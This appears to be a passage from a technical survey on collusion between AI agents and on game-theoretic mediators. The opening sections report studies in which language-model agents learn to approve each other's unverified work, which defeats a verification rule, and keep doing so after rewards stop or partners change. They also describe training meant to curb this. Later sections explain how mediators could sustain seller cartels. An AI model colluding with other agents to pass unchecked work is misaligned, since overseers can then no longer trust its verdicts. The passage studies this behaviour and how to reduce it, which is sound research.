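*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether the behaviour lasts once it has started, using a shorter version of the game with code-checking tasks and three models. For each model, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time, then restarted each with one thing changed. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

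| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
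| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both memories erased, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted without the log, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to sustain it. A penalty with an explanation worked well on one model and had only a modest effect on the other two.

Mutual acceptance fell to zero after one agent was replaced because the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts for the three models, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Within five episodes, mutual acceptance had returned in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer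 used a different model, the case closest to agents from independent developers.

Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learners, by contrast, stopped colluding as soon as they met new partners. Cahyono attributes the difference to what the agents had learned. A Q-learner's policy is fitted to one rival, while the language model had learned to accept a summary as enough evidence, whoever sent it. Incentives probably matter too. An agent loses nothing by approving a stranger's work but can lose profit by holding a high price against a stranger, so the result may not carry over to pricing. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents did not start from competitive behaviour in either, so he could not tell whether non-competitive behaviour had persisted from earlier play or was the agents' default.

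Since the weights never change, the behaviour can persist only through the agents' records. Erasing both agents' memories ended it in every case, but erasing only part of them usually did not. GPT-6-Luna stopped when it lost its past messages, while DeepSeek continued almost unchanged whichever part Cahyono removed. He had selected histories in which the behaviour formed within ten episodes, so these results may overstate how persistent it is in general.

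Making the rule possible to follow worked best. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been approving each other's work without evidence began reading the logs. The three models accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases.

### Training agents to keep to the rule

An operator cannot always repair the rule, and erasing an agent's memory also removes what makes it useful over a long task. Luo, Fu and colleagues instead changed the model's weights through further training. The obvious approach is to reward correct verdicts and add a penalty for accepting faulty work, but their analysis shows why it is unreliable. If a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection costs 1 and a wrong acceptance costs $1+\lambda$, then rejecting without the log is the better choice only when

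$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.87$ the extra penalty must exceed about 11, and at $p=0.95$ it must exceed 36. A developer would have to keep raising it as the agents improved.

The PROVE method rewards a verdict according to the evidence behind it. An agent that has received the full log gains 1 for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. An agent without the log gets 0 for rejecting and loses 1 for accepting, even if the work was correct. Without the log, rejecting is therefore better than accepting at any value of $p$, but reading the log and judging correctly earns more than either. The training also rewards the agent for completing its own task. In a comparison a third of the way through training, leaving out that reward lowered task success from 86.7 to 80.8 percent.

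Luo, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On held-out ten-episode sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, while task success barely changed (from 87.0 to 86.5 percent). The trained agents still accepted in 92 percent of cases when the full log could be sent and had arrived, the same share as before training. They also kept to the rule when its wording or the message limit changed.

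When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, while the untrained agent continued to do so in 69 percent. One developer can therefore make its own agent a more dependable checker without the other developer's cooperation, but cannot correct the other agent's behavior just by pairing the two.

All of these tests used the same kind of game, and the training requires a program that can check whether the complete log arrived. Pricing has no equivalent check because developers rarely know the competitive price in a real market.

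## Mediators that recommend actions

In the experiments so far, the agents settled on an outcome through their own learning, their prompts or the messages they sent each other. A mediator can instead choose an outcome in advance and recommend an action to each agent. The mediators in this section give advice, collect information and sometimes make payments, but the agents still choose their own actions (mediators that play on an agent's behalf come later). Their advice works only if each agent does at least as well by following it as by ignoring it.

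### Private advice in the game of Chicken

Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or go.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken. It has two Nash equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one driver goes and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium each driver yields with probability 2/3, so they crash one time in nine. Yielding earns an average of $6\cdot\tfrac23+2\cdot\tfrac13\approx4.67$ and going earns $7\cdot\tfrac23\approx4.67$, so neither driver has a reason to change.

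Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver its own part. A driver told to go can infer that the other was told to yield, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. If a driver is told to yield, the other is equally likely to have been told to go or to yield, so obeying earns 4 on average and going earns 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

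The mediator can do better by changing the probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that it tells both to yield, $r$ the probability of each outcome in which only one goes, and $s$ the probability that it tells both to go. The drivers obey if

$$\text{told to go:}\quad 7r \ge 6r+2s \;\Longleftrightarrow\; r\ge 2s,$$
$$\text{told to yield:}\quad 6p+2r \ge 7p \;\Longleftrightarrow\; p\le 2r.$$

Each driver earns $6p+9r$ on average. Crashes earn nothing, so the best scheme has $s=0$ and $p+2r=1$. The second constraint then limits $p$ to 1/2. With $p=1/2$ and $r=1/4$, each driver earns 5.25, and no other correlated equilibrium gives a higher total. A driver told to yield is indifferent between yielding and going, because the other yields with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. If the mediator told both to yield more often, a driver told to yield would prefer to go.

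A public announcement of the joint action could not achieve this. If both drivers heard "both yield", each would know the other was about to yield and would go, getting 7 instead of 6. Drivers will follow a public announcement only if the announced play is a Nash equilibrium, so a public mediator can only switch between Nash equilibria. In Chicken, these have total payoffs of 9, 9 and 9.33, compared with 10.5 under the best private scheme. If both drivers are to get the same payoff, a public mediator can therefore give them at most 4.67 each, which they can get without it. A public coin was enough in Bach or Stravinsky because both joint outings were already equilibria.

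Advice alone also has little effect in the one-round pricing game, where every correlated equilibrium keeps prices close to the Nash level. When sellers meet repeatedly, a mediator has many more outcomes to choose from, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria. Two sellers with different costs could use the mediator to settle how to divide the gain from high prices. Commercial price recommendations, covered in a later section, raise the concern that sellers could coordinate in this way.

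### Computing the best advice

The calculation for Chicken is a small linear program, which means that it maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. For a general game, the variables are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of each joint action $a$, and the mediator solves

$$\max_\sigma \sum_a \sigma(a)\,w(a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\right]\ge 0$$

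for every player $i$, every recommendation $a_i$ and every alternative $b_i$. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The function $w$ is the mediator's objective. It could be the players' total payoff, the benefit to customers or the mediator's own revenue, and the constraints would stay the same.

With two sellers and 15 prices each, the problem has 225 probabilities and 420 incentive constraints, which a computer handles easily. Each additional seller multiplies the number of joint actions by 15, so writing out the problem soon becomes impractical.

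### Games that unfold over time

In a negotiation, the players act at different times and learn things along the way. If the mediator revealed its whole plan at the start, players might learn enough to make disobedience worthwhile. The mediator may also need information that only the players have, and they may lie to it.

Game theorists represent such situations as a tree where each branch is an action or a chance event and each endpoint gives the payoffs. One standard solution, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, has the mediator recommend each action only when the player reaches that decision. This mediator does not pass information from one player to another. Finding the best equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is fast on large trees.

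Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that the problem becomes easier if the mediator can listen and remember. They add the mediator to the game as an extra player and split each decision into three steps:

1. **Report.** The player tells the mediator what it knows, lies or stays silent.
2. **Recommend.** The mediator recommends an action, using everything that all the players have told it so far.
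3. **Act.** The player takes whatever action it likes.

Two simplifications keep the enlarged game manageable. The revelation principle lets the mediator consider only schemes in which each player does best by reporting truthfully and following the recommendations. If players would lie predictably under another scheme, the mediator could ask for the truth, apply the same distortion itself and produce the same outcome. Also, an equilibrium needs to deter only one player at a time from deviating, so the game can omit everything that happens after a second player deviates.

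The remaining problem is a larger version of the program for Chicken. The variables describe the mediator's strategy, and the constraints require that no player gains from any plan for lying to the mediator or disobeying it. There are too many such plans to list, so the program finds the value of the best one by working backwards, with one extra variable at each decision point for the most a deviating player could earn from there on. The program's size, and hence the time needed to solve it, grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

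The tree can still be very large. With 15 prices, three rounds of the two-seller pricing game have $225^3$, or about 11.4 million, possible endings. The method therefore suits short negotiations much better than pricing over hundreds of rounds.

A mediator that remembers what every player has told it makes the calculation easier. In Zhang and Sandholm's framework, the mediator in the older notions is a player that forgets what it heard from everyone except the player it is currently advising. Planning for a forgetful player is hard because its later decisions cannot build on its earlier ones. They argue that a mediator with a memory should be modelled as having one, and this seems right for software that can keep a log.

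### Messages that players can prove

A mediator must make telling the truth worthwhile for every player, which limits what it can achieve. In a communication equilibrium, players can send any message, true or false, whereas in a certification equilibrium, some messages are available only to players for whom they are true.

A constructed example shows how much difference proof can make. A seller offers a software component that works with probability 1/2, and only the seller knows whether it does. The buyer gains 1 from a working component and loses 2 from a faulty one. The seller earns 1 from any sale.

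If the seller can report anything, it will make whichever report leads to more sales. The mediator therefore cannot recommend buying more often when the component works than when it is faulty. A buyer that buys equally often in both cases loses 0.5 per purchase on average, so it will not buy at all, and both parties earn nothing.

Now suppose the seller of a working component can attach a test result that a faulty one could never produce. The mediator recommends buying if and only if it receives this result. The buyer follows the recommendation, and the buyer and seller each earn 0.5 on average.

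Proof makes other outcomes possible too. The mediator could recommend every working component and also half of the faulty ones whose sellers admit the fault. Sellers of faulty components would then admit it, because staying silent would bring no sale. A recommended component would work with probability 2/3, so the buyer would break even and be willing to buy. The seller would earn 0.75 and the buyer nothing. Across all possible schemes, the reachable payoffs, with the seller's listed first, form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). Without proof, only (0, 0) is reachable.

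Making false messages impossible never shrinks the set of reachable outcomes. Each possible lie is a deviation the mediator has to deter, so ruling it out removes a constraint. In the extreme case, players can reveal the truth or stay silent but cannot lie, which Zhang and Sandholm call a full-certification equilibrium.

Their polynomial-time result for partial proof also assumes the nested range condition, under which a player that can pass for another type can also send every message that type could send. Suppose that a seller with a cost of 2 can pass for one with a cost of 3, and a seller with a cost of 3 can pass for one with a cost of 4, but a seller with a cost of 2 cannot pass for one with a cost of 4. This violates the condition, so the revelation principle can fail, and the best scheme might require a player to misreport.

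Zhang and Sandholm computed the highest total payoff that a mediator could achieve in several small two-player games. The table compares the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, where players cannot lie but the mediator keeps no memory across players, with the two kinds of equilibrium in which the mediator does keep such memory.

| Game | No memory across players, no lies | Memory, lies possible | Memory, no lies |
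|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 9.08 | 0.82 | 10.00 |
| Ridesharing | 10.79 | 11.46 | 11.49 |
| Battleship | -0.53 | -0.75 | -0.53 |

Lying reduced the best total in the negotiation game from 10 to less than 1. It made almost no difference in the ridesharing game, where drivers move around a small network looking for customers. Both mediators with a memory did better in ridesharing because they could pass useful information from one driver to the other. Ruling out lies also cut the time for the ridesharing calculation from nearly eight minutes to about 0.2 seconds.

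So a certifier can be valuable without ever recommending anything, if it makes some claims impossible to fake. These calculations assume that proofs are available, but proofs of claims about an agent's code or training may be difficult to provide.

### Testing whether advice is sound

An agent may have good reason to doubt a mediator. The mediator could have faulty code or wrong information about the players' payoffs, and it may not reveal how it works. In *Learning When to Take Advice*, Hines and Larson (2012) propose a statistical test that agents can run while they play.

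The mediator publishes the probabilities it uses for each joint action, but it sends each agent's recommendation privately. Agents can see one another's actions but not one another's payoffs. Each agent first checks whether the incentive constraints hold for its own payoffs. If they do, it follows the recommendations for a fixed test period. Otherwise it plays a randomly chosen strategy for that period, and this deviation shows up in the record of play.

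At the end of the period, the agents that followed the advice compare how often each joint action occurred with the published probabilities. They use Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_a \frac{(\text{observed}_a-\text{expected}_a)^2}{\text{expected}_a}.$$

A large value suggests that some agent has rejected the mediator's advice. Any agent that gets such a value returns to its usual learning rule, while the others keep following the mediator.

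Hines and Larson illustrate this with a two-player game with two actions each. The test needs 2,100 rounds to keep the chance of either kind of error at about 10 percent. In one example, the published advice is a correlated equilibrium. The statistic is about 4.7, below the cut-off of 6.25, so the agents keep following the advice. In another, the advice violates one agent's constraints and that agent plays at random. This puts the statistic in the thousands, and the other agent stops following the advice.

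The test shows whether advice is self-enforcing, but not whether it is good. In the first example, the published probabilities are the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1.67. The game also has equilibria with payoffs of (2, 5) and (5, 2), and both players would do better in either one. The mediator's advice would still pass the test, and agents following it would keep getting 1.67.

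Any single test can give the wrong result, so Hines and Larson also describe an endless series of increasingly long and accurate tests, separated by much longer periods of ordinary play. With probability one, the agents make only finitely many mistakes. They converge to the mediator's advice if it is a correlated equilibrium, and otherwise do no worse in the long run than with their own learning rules.

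These guarantees assume that all the agents run the test honestly, on the same timetable and with the same settings, and that the mediator never changes its probabilities. Agents from different developers would need a way to agree on the timetable. An agent that expects to do better without the mediator could deliberately spoil a test by playing at random. Testing is also slow. At one round every 15 minutes, 2,100 rounds take about 22 days, and a market with 225 price pairs instead of four joint actions would presumably need far more rounds.

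### Steering learners with payments

Agents that have already settled on a poor equilibrium may ignore even good advice. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) considers a mediator that can also pay the players. It assumes the players are learners whose average external regret vanishes when payments are included in their earnings. The mediator knows the game and a bound on the players' regret, but need not know which learning rules they use.

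Suppose the mediator wants to move the players to a particular pure Nash equilibrium. In each round, it pays a small bonus $\alpha$ to each player that follows the target. If someone else deviates, it also pays that player compensation as large as the whole range of payoffs. A player that deviates receives no payment.

In Chicken, let the target be that the row driver goes and the column driver yields, with a bonus of 0.1 and compensation of 7. Including payments, the drivers now face this game:

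| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 13.1 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7.1, 2.1 | 7.1, 0 |

Whatever the other driver does, the row driver now does better by going and the column driver by yielding. Learners with no external regret must therefore move to the target. Once they are there, the mediator pays each driver only 0.1, because the large promised payments apply only when a driver departs from the target.

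The bonus $\alpha$ can shrink as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Following the target beats any alternative by at least $\alpha$, so each departure adds at least $\alpha$ to a player's regret. If the average regret is 0.0001 per round (with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1), a bonus of 0.01 limits a player's departures to at most 1 percent of rounds. A smaller bonus would reduce payments in ordinary rounds but allow more departures, each of which can trigger compensation. Zhang and colleagues balance these effects by setting $\alpha$ to roughly the square root of the average regret. For common learning rules, the average payment and the distance from the target then shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes sixteen times as many rounds.

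Zhang and colleagues prove that the total payment must still grow without limit. With a fixed total budget, some learners could stay at a poor equilibrium for almost the entire game and still meet their regret bound. They would leave it only in rounds when the mediator paid them enough, and eventually the money would run out.

Steering is harder in games that unfold over time if the mediator sees only what happened and not what the players would have done elsewhere in the game tree. It may then need to offer a reward at a point the players rarely reach, and that reward must be large to compensate. No fixed cap on payments works for all such games. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds $T$, but the bound on average payments falls only in proportion to $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. In experiments on small games, the learners did much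 better than these bounds guarantee, and in most cases they reached the exact target with a cap of no more than eight times the payoff range.

Payments alone cannot steer players to every mixed equilibrium, but adding advice solves this problem. The mediator's target is for players to follow its recommendations, and it pays them for doing so in the same way. It could then steer the two drivers to the scheme that earns them 5.25 each. The bonus helps there because a driver told to yield would otherwise be indifferent between obeying and not. The learners must be able to base their actions on the advice, and their regret must include what they could have gained by responding to it differently. In one version of the method, the mediator computes the best equilibrium while steering the players towards it.

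Vanishing payments can only lead players to an equilibrium of the game they are playing. In the one-round test market, two sellers at the monopoly price of 1.925 could each gain 0.074 per potential customer by undercutting, so a mediator would have to pay each of them at least that much in every round. But the sellers could provide the money themselves. Suppose each deposits 0.08 per potential customer in every round and gets it back only if it charges the monopoly price. Undercutting would then earn at most 0.332, compared with 0.337 for keeping the price high. Neither seller would lose its deposit, and customers would pay the monopoly price. This would require an explicit agreement, so existing competition law could presumably cover it.

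### Trust and the mediator's objective

All of these schemes require the players to trust the mediator with private information. In Chicken, the best scheme would fail if the mediator leaked one driver's instruction to the other, because a driver that knew the other was yielding would go. A mediator that promises payments must also commit to them in advance because, as Zhang and Sandholm point out, it would otherwise have no reason to pay once the players had acted.

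Players can sometimes replace the mediator with a protocol for exchanging messages among themselves. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) reviews results of this kind. One result, for messages that arrive in fixed rounds, holds against groups of up to $k$ cheating players if there are more than $2k$ players in total and the others have a suitable way to punish cheaters. Even with $k=1$, this requires at least three players, so the result doesn't apply to a market with two sellers.

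A trustworthy mediator may still serve somebody else's interests. Suppose a mediator in Chicken wants the drivers to do as badly as possible. Under the same incentive constraints, it can tell both drivers to go with probability 0.2 and only one of them to go the rest of the time. A driver told to yield knows that the other is going, so it obeys. A driver told to go is indifferent, because the other yields with probability 2/3. On average, the drivers crash in one round out of five and earn 3.6 each, less than the 4.67 they would get in the mixed equilibrium without a mediator. Yet neither driver would gain by being the only one to ignore the advice, so the mediator would pass Hines and Larson's test.

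The same choice arises with the software component. A mediator that wants the highest total payoff would recommend only working components, while one paid by the seller would also recommend half of the faulty ones. The buyer would have no reason to disobey either mediator. Customers outside the game are in an even weaker position, because the incentive constraints include only the players' payoffs. Evaluating a mediator therefore requires knowing its objective as well as checking that players are willing to follow its advice.

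### Joint deviations by groups

In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying the mediator alone, but two players might gain by disobeying together. Geffner and Tennenholtz give the example of three pirates who share 300 coins. If all three cooperate, each gets 100. A single defector gains nothing, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. But if exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 each.

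In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their actions together. Many games have no such equilibrium. Geffner and Tennenholtz use a weaker standard, the semi-strong equilibrium, which ignores a joint deviation if one of its members would gain by abandoning it. They give the pirates an extra action, betrayal. If exactly two pirates refuse to cooperate and one of them betrays the other, the betrayer takes all 300 coins. Two pirates who plan to defect together can then no longer rely on each other, so cooperation becomes a semi-strong equilibrium.

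They prove that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs, by adding actions that players have no reason to use while everyone keeps to the equilibrium. If the equilibrium involves no randomisation, the new action can be to report whoever has deviated from it. When players randomise, an outsider cannot tell a deviation from a random draw, so the new actions let players bet on what others will do. The theorem also covers games in which players have private information, such as a mediator's recommendations. But the designer must be able to attach large rewards and penalties to the new actions, or at least convince the players that it can.

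Collusion between sellers is a joint deviation of this kind. In the one-round test market, the competitive outcome is already semi-strong, because sellers that moved to the monopoly price together would then undercut each other. When the market repeats, however, patient sellers can hold the monopoly price with the grim trigger, and a mediator that recommended competitive prices would have to persuade them to give it up. With a discount factor of 0.95, setting off the trigger costs a seller about 2.1 per potential customer, or about six rounds of monopoly profit. A reward for reporting the arrangement would have to exceed that amount.

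## Mediators that act for the players or influence which agents are deployed

Advice cannot produce cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by defecting, whatever the advice. In 2006, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a mediator that can also play on behalf of any player that chooses to delegate its move. A player that declines chooses its own action.

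### Delegation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each set of players that might delegate to it. Suppose two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (Tennenholtz, 2008) uses the same scheme with slightly different payoffs.

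| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delegate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players delegate, each earns 3. If one acts for itself instead, the mediator defects against it, so it earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegation by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. But delegating earns as much as defecting if the other player acts for itself, and more if the other player delegates.

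Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, give the general definition. For every set $T$ of players, the mediator has a probability distribution $\psi_T$ over joint actions for that set, and it draws from $\psi_T$ when exactly those players delegate. With $N$ as the set of all players, the scheme is a mediated equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every action $b_i$,

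$$\mathbb{E}_{\psi_N}[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\psi_{N\setminus i}}[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})].$$

This is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, except that the other players' actions on the right-hand side come from a different distribution, which the mediator can choose to make refusal unattractive. With two players, the mediator can therefore support any pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to. These are roughly the payoffs the folk theorem allows, but the mediator can support them without a repeated game or patient players.

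A mediator that threatens harsher punishment can support more outcomes, but carrying out the threat can hurt the players who delegated to it. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with diners who reserve tables at restaurants of limited size. To punish one diner who acts alone, a mediator sends everyone else to that diner's restaurant, and many of them go without a meal as well. The mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because it punishes by defecting, which is also the best move for its lone client.

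### A cartel in a single round

The same device works for the two sellers in the standard test market. The mediator announces that it will charge the monopoly price of 1.925 for both sellers if both delegate, and the Nash price of 1.473 for a seller that delegates alone. The table shows a seller's profit for each of its choices, with the rival's choices along the top.

| Own choice | Rival at 1.925 | Rival at 1.662 | Rival at 1.473 | Rival delegates |
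|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 1.662 | 0.412 | 0.293 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Delegate | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.223 | 0.337 |

If both sellers delegate, each earns 0.337. A seller that withdraws to undercut its rival can earn at most 0.223, because the rival's price is already 1.473 instead of 1.925. The grim trigger required a discount factor of at least 0.39, and the sellers had to detect price cuts after they happened. Delegation removes the incentive to undercut in a single round, even if the sellers place no value on future profits.

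With the mediator, repeated elimination also no longer protects customers. It still rules out 1.925 and then 1.662 as prices that a seller sets for itself, but charging the Nash price of 1.473 and delegating both survive, so Nisan and Zerah's theorem about domination-avoiding learners no longer guarantees competitive prices. The learners might well end up colluding through the mediator, since delegating never earns less than charging the Nash price and earns more whenever the rival delegates too.

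Delegation is not harmful in itself, since the two villages that share a lake could use the same mediator to hold each other to modest catches. The mediator's announced plan has the same form for the villages as for the sellers, so an observer can judge whether it is harmful only by knowing who, if anyone, loses when the players gain. The sellers never need to speak to each other, because each separately accepts a third party's published terms. The legal position is therefore less obvious than it was for the deposit scheme, and commercial pricing software raises the same issue.

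### Deviations by groups

Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced their mediators mainly to obtain strong equilibria, in which no group of players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. Few games have such an equilibrium without a mediator. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator added. Delegation by both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, because no other outcome gives both of them more than 3.

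The cartel also qualifies, since no pair of prices gives both sellers more than the monopoly profit. The mediator makes the competitive outcome less stable. The one-round Nash price was at least semi-strong without a mediator, because at least one seller would abandon any joint price rise. Now both sellers can raise prices by delegating to the mediator, and neither wants to back out. The competitive outcome is no longer even semi-strong, so it is less stable than the cartel.

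Delegation can also stop two of Geffner and Tennenholtz's three pirates from defecting together and splitting the treasure, without giving anyone the option of betrayal. Suppose a mediator cooperates for its clients if at least two pirates delegate, and defects for a pirate who delegates alone. If two pirates leave the mediator and both defect, it defects for the third, and the treasure is again split equally among all three. If only one of the two defects, the other gets nothing. No pair can therefore gain by leaving, and the three pirates cannot all get more than 100 each from a treasure of 300.

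Tennenholtz reports two general results for symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and payoffs. A strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff exists if the game is balanced, meaning that the players can divide the total so that no group would do better on its own. If the equilibrium only has to withstand groups of up to $k$ players, one with the highest possible total payoff exists whenever $k!$ divides the number of players. An even number of players is enough for pairs, and a multiple of six is enough for groups of up to three. When $k!$ does not divide the number of players, such an equilibrium may or may not exist. It does exist in the pirate example, which has three players and $k = 2$.

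In these examples, the mediator knows only who has delegated. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) compares mediators with different amounts of information and finds a natural class that can bring about fair, efficient outcomes that are stable against deviations by groups of players.

### Players who differ

In a symmetric game, a mediator can always reach the highest total payoff if it only has to deter players from leaving one at a time. Davis and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to ten computing jobs and two machines. The first machine is instant unless all ten jobs use it, in which case each waits one minute. The second always takes slightly more than a minute. Each job finishes sooner on the first machine whatever the others do, so all ten use it and wait ten minutes in total. A mediator that plays for all ten can send one job, chosen at random, to the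 second machine, which cuts the total wait to just over a minute. If a job refuses to delegate, the mediator sends all the others to the first machine, so that job waits at least a minute.

This works because the jobs are interchangeable and each gets the bad assignment equally often on average. It can fail when the jobs differ. In another of Davis and colleagues' examples, a small job of size 1 and a large one of size 2.41 share a fast machine, where the wait equals the total load, and a slow one, where the wait is 3.83 times the load. The total wait, weighted by job size, is lowest when only the small job uses the slow machine. But the small job would then wait 3.83, and it could wait at most 3.41 by choosing the fast machine itself. The mediator could compensate the small job by sometimes sending the large job to the slow machine instead, but that would cancel the savings. The best it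 can do is leave both jobs on the fast machine, which makes the weighted total wait 21 percent higher than the minimum. Davis and colleagues prove that 21 percent is the worst case for two jobs when waits are proportional to load.

Sellers with different costs could face the same problem. Joint profit may be highest when the high-cost seller sells very little, but that seller will not delegate to the mediator if it would earn more by competing. Without side payments, the mediator would have to run a less profitable cartel.

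### Training a mediator alongside the agents

In a longer game, the best actions for the mediator to take for each set of clients may not be known in advance. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train the mediator at the same time as the agents. Each agent learned only from its own experience and had an additional action, delegating to the mediator. The mediator learned a separate policy for every possible coalition (set of delegating agents). The agents and the mediator all used an actor-critic method, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward.

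The simplest version, which Ivanov and colleagues call the naive mediator, maximises the total reward of its current coalition. This can go wrong in two ways. A client may get less than it would on its own and leave, or an outsider may profit so much from the coalition's cooperation that it prefers not to join. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. Writing $V_i(C)$ for the reward that agent $i$ can expect when the coalition is $C$, they require that

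$$\mathbb{E}[V_i(C)] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_i(C\setminus\{i\})] \quad\text{for agents in } C,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[V_i(C\cup\{i\})] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_i(C)] \quad\text{for agents outside } C.$$

The averages run over the coalitions that actually form. The first constraint makes joining worthwhile, and the second prevents outsiders from free-riding.

To enforce the constraints, the mediator gives each one an adjustable weight. When it chooses an action for client $i$, it maximises

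$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward. The weight $\lambda_i$ rises while client $i$ would be better off outside, so the mediator treats that client better. The weight $\mu_j$ rises while outsider $j$ would be worse off inside, so the mediator gives outsiders less to exploit. To make these comparisons, the critic has to estimate what each agent would earn both inside and outside the coalition.

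In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive mediator was enough to produce cooperation. Without it, the agents almost never cooperated. With it, both delegated about 96 percent of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate when both had delegated and to defect when only one had.

Free-riding appeared in a public goods game with three agents. Each agent could contribute one unit to a common pot, which was then doubled and shared equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, each of them gains 1/3 and the third gains 4/3, so the third agent does better by staying out. The mediator can remove this incentive by contributing for a coalition of two only 75 percent of the time, which reduces the outsider's expected gain to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The constrained mediator learned to contribute 77 percent of the time without being given the solution.

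The table gives average rewards in this game and in a ten-turn version where contributions compound, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Public goods game | No mediator | Naive | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, 3 agents | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| One round, 10 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| One round, 25 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Ten turns, 3 agents, delegating turn by turn | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
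| Ten turns, 3 agents, delegating for the whole game | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ten turns, 10 agents, delegating turn by turn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

The constraints mattered most in large groups. In the one-round game with ten agents, contributing benefits a coalition only if it has more than five members, and with the naive mediator, agents delegated only 16 percent of the time.

Longer commitments also helped, because the arrangement then has to be worthwhile only on average. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which the first agent loses 1 from mutual cooperation in the first round and gains 2 from it in the second. The first agent delegated in the first round about 1 percent of the time when agents could decide each round separately, compared with 99 percent when it had to decide once for both rounds.

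Agents that delegate voluntarily may still split the payoff unevenly. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earned 1 from mutual defection and 2 from mutual cooperation, but the second agent could also sacrifice its whole payoff to give the first agent 5. When both delegated, the naive mediator chose the sacrifice about 85 percent of the time, so the second agent almost always refused to delegate. The constrained mediator chose the sacrifice about 40 percent of the time and mutual cooperation otherwise, and both agents almost always delegated. At those rates, the first agent earns about 3.2 and the second about 1.2, only slightly more than the 1 it would get without the mediator.

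These games are small and were chosen so that the best outcome was known in advance. The results show only that a mediator can learn to reach it. Ivanov and colleagues did not try to protect against groups of agents leaving together, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. The critic also needs every agent's observations and rewards during training. Competing firms might be reluctant to give these to a third party, although sellers hoping to form a cartel would have good reason to.

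### Mediators for language-model agents

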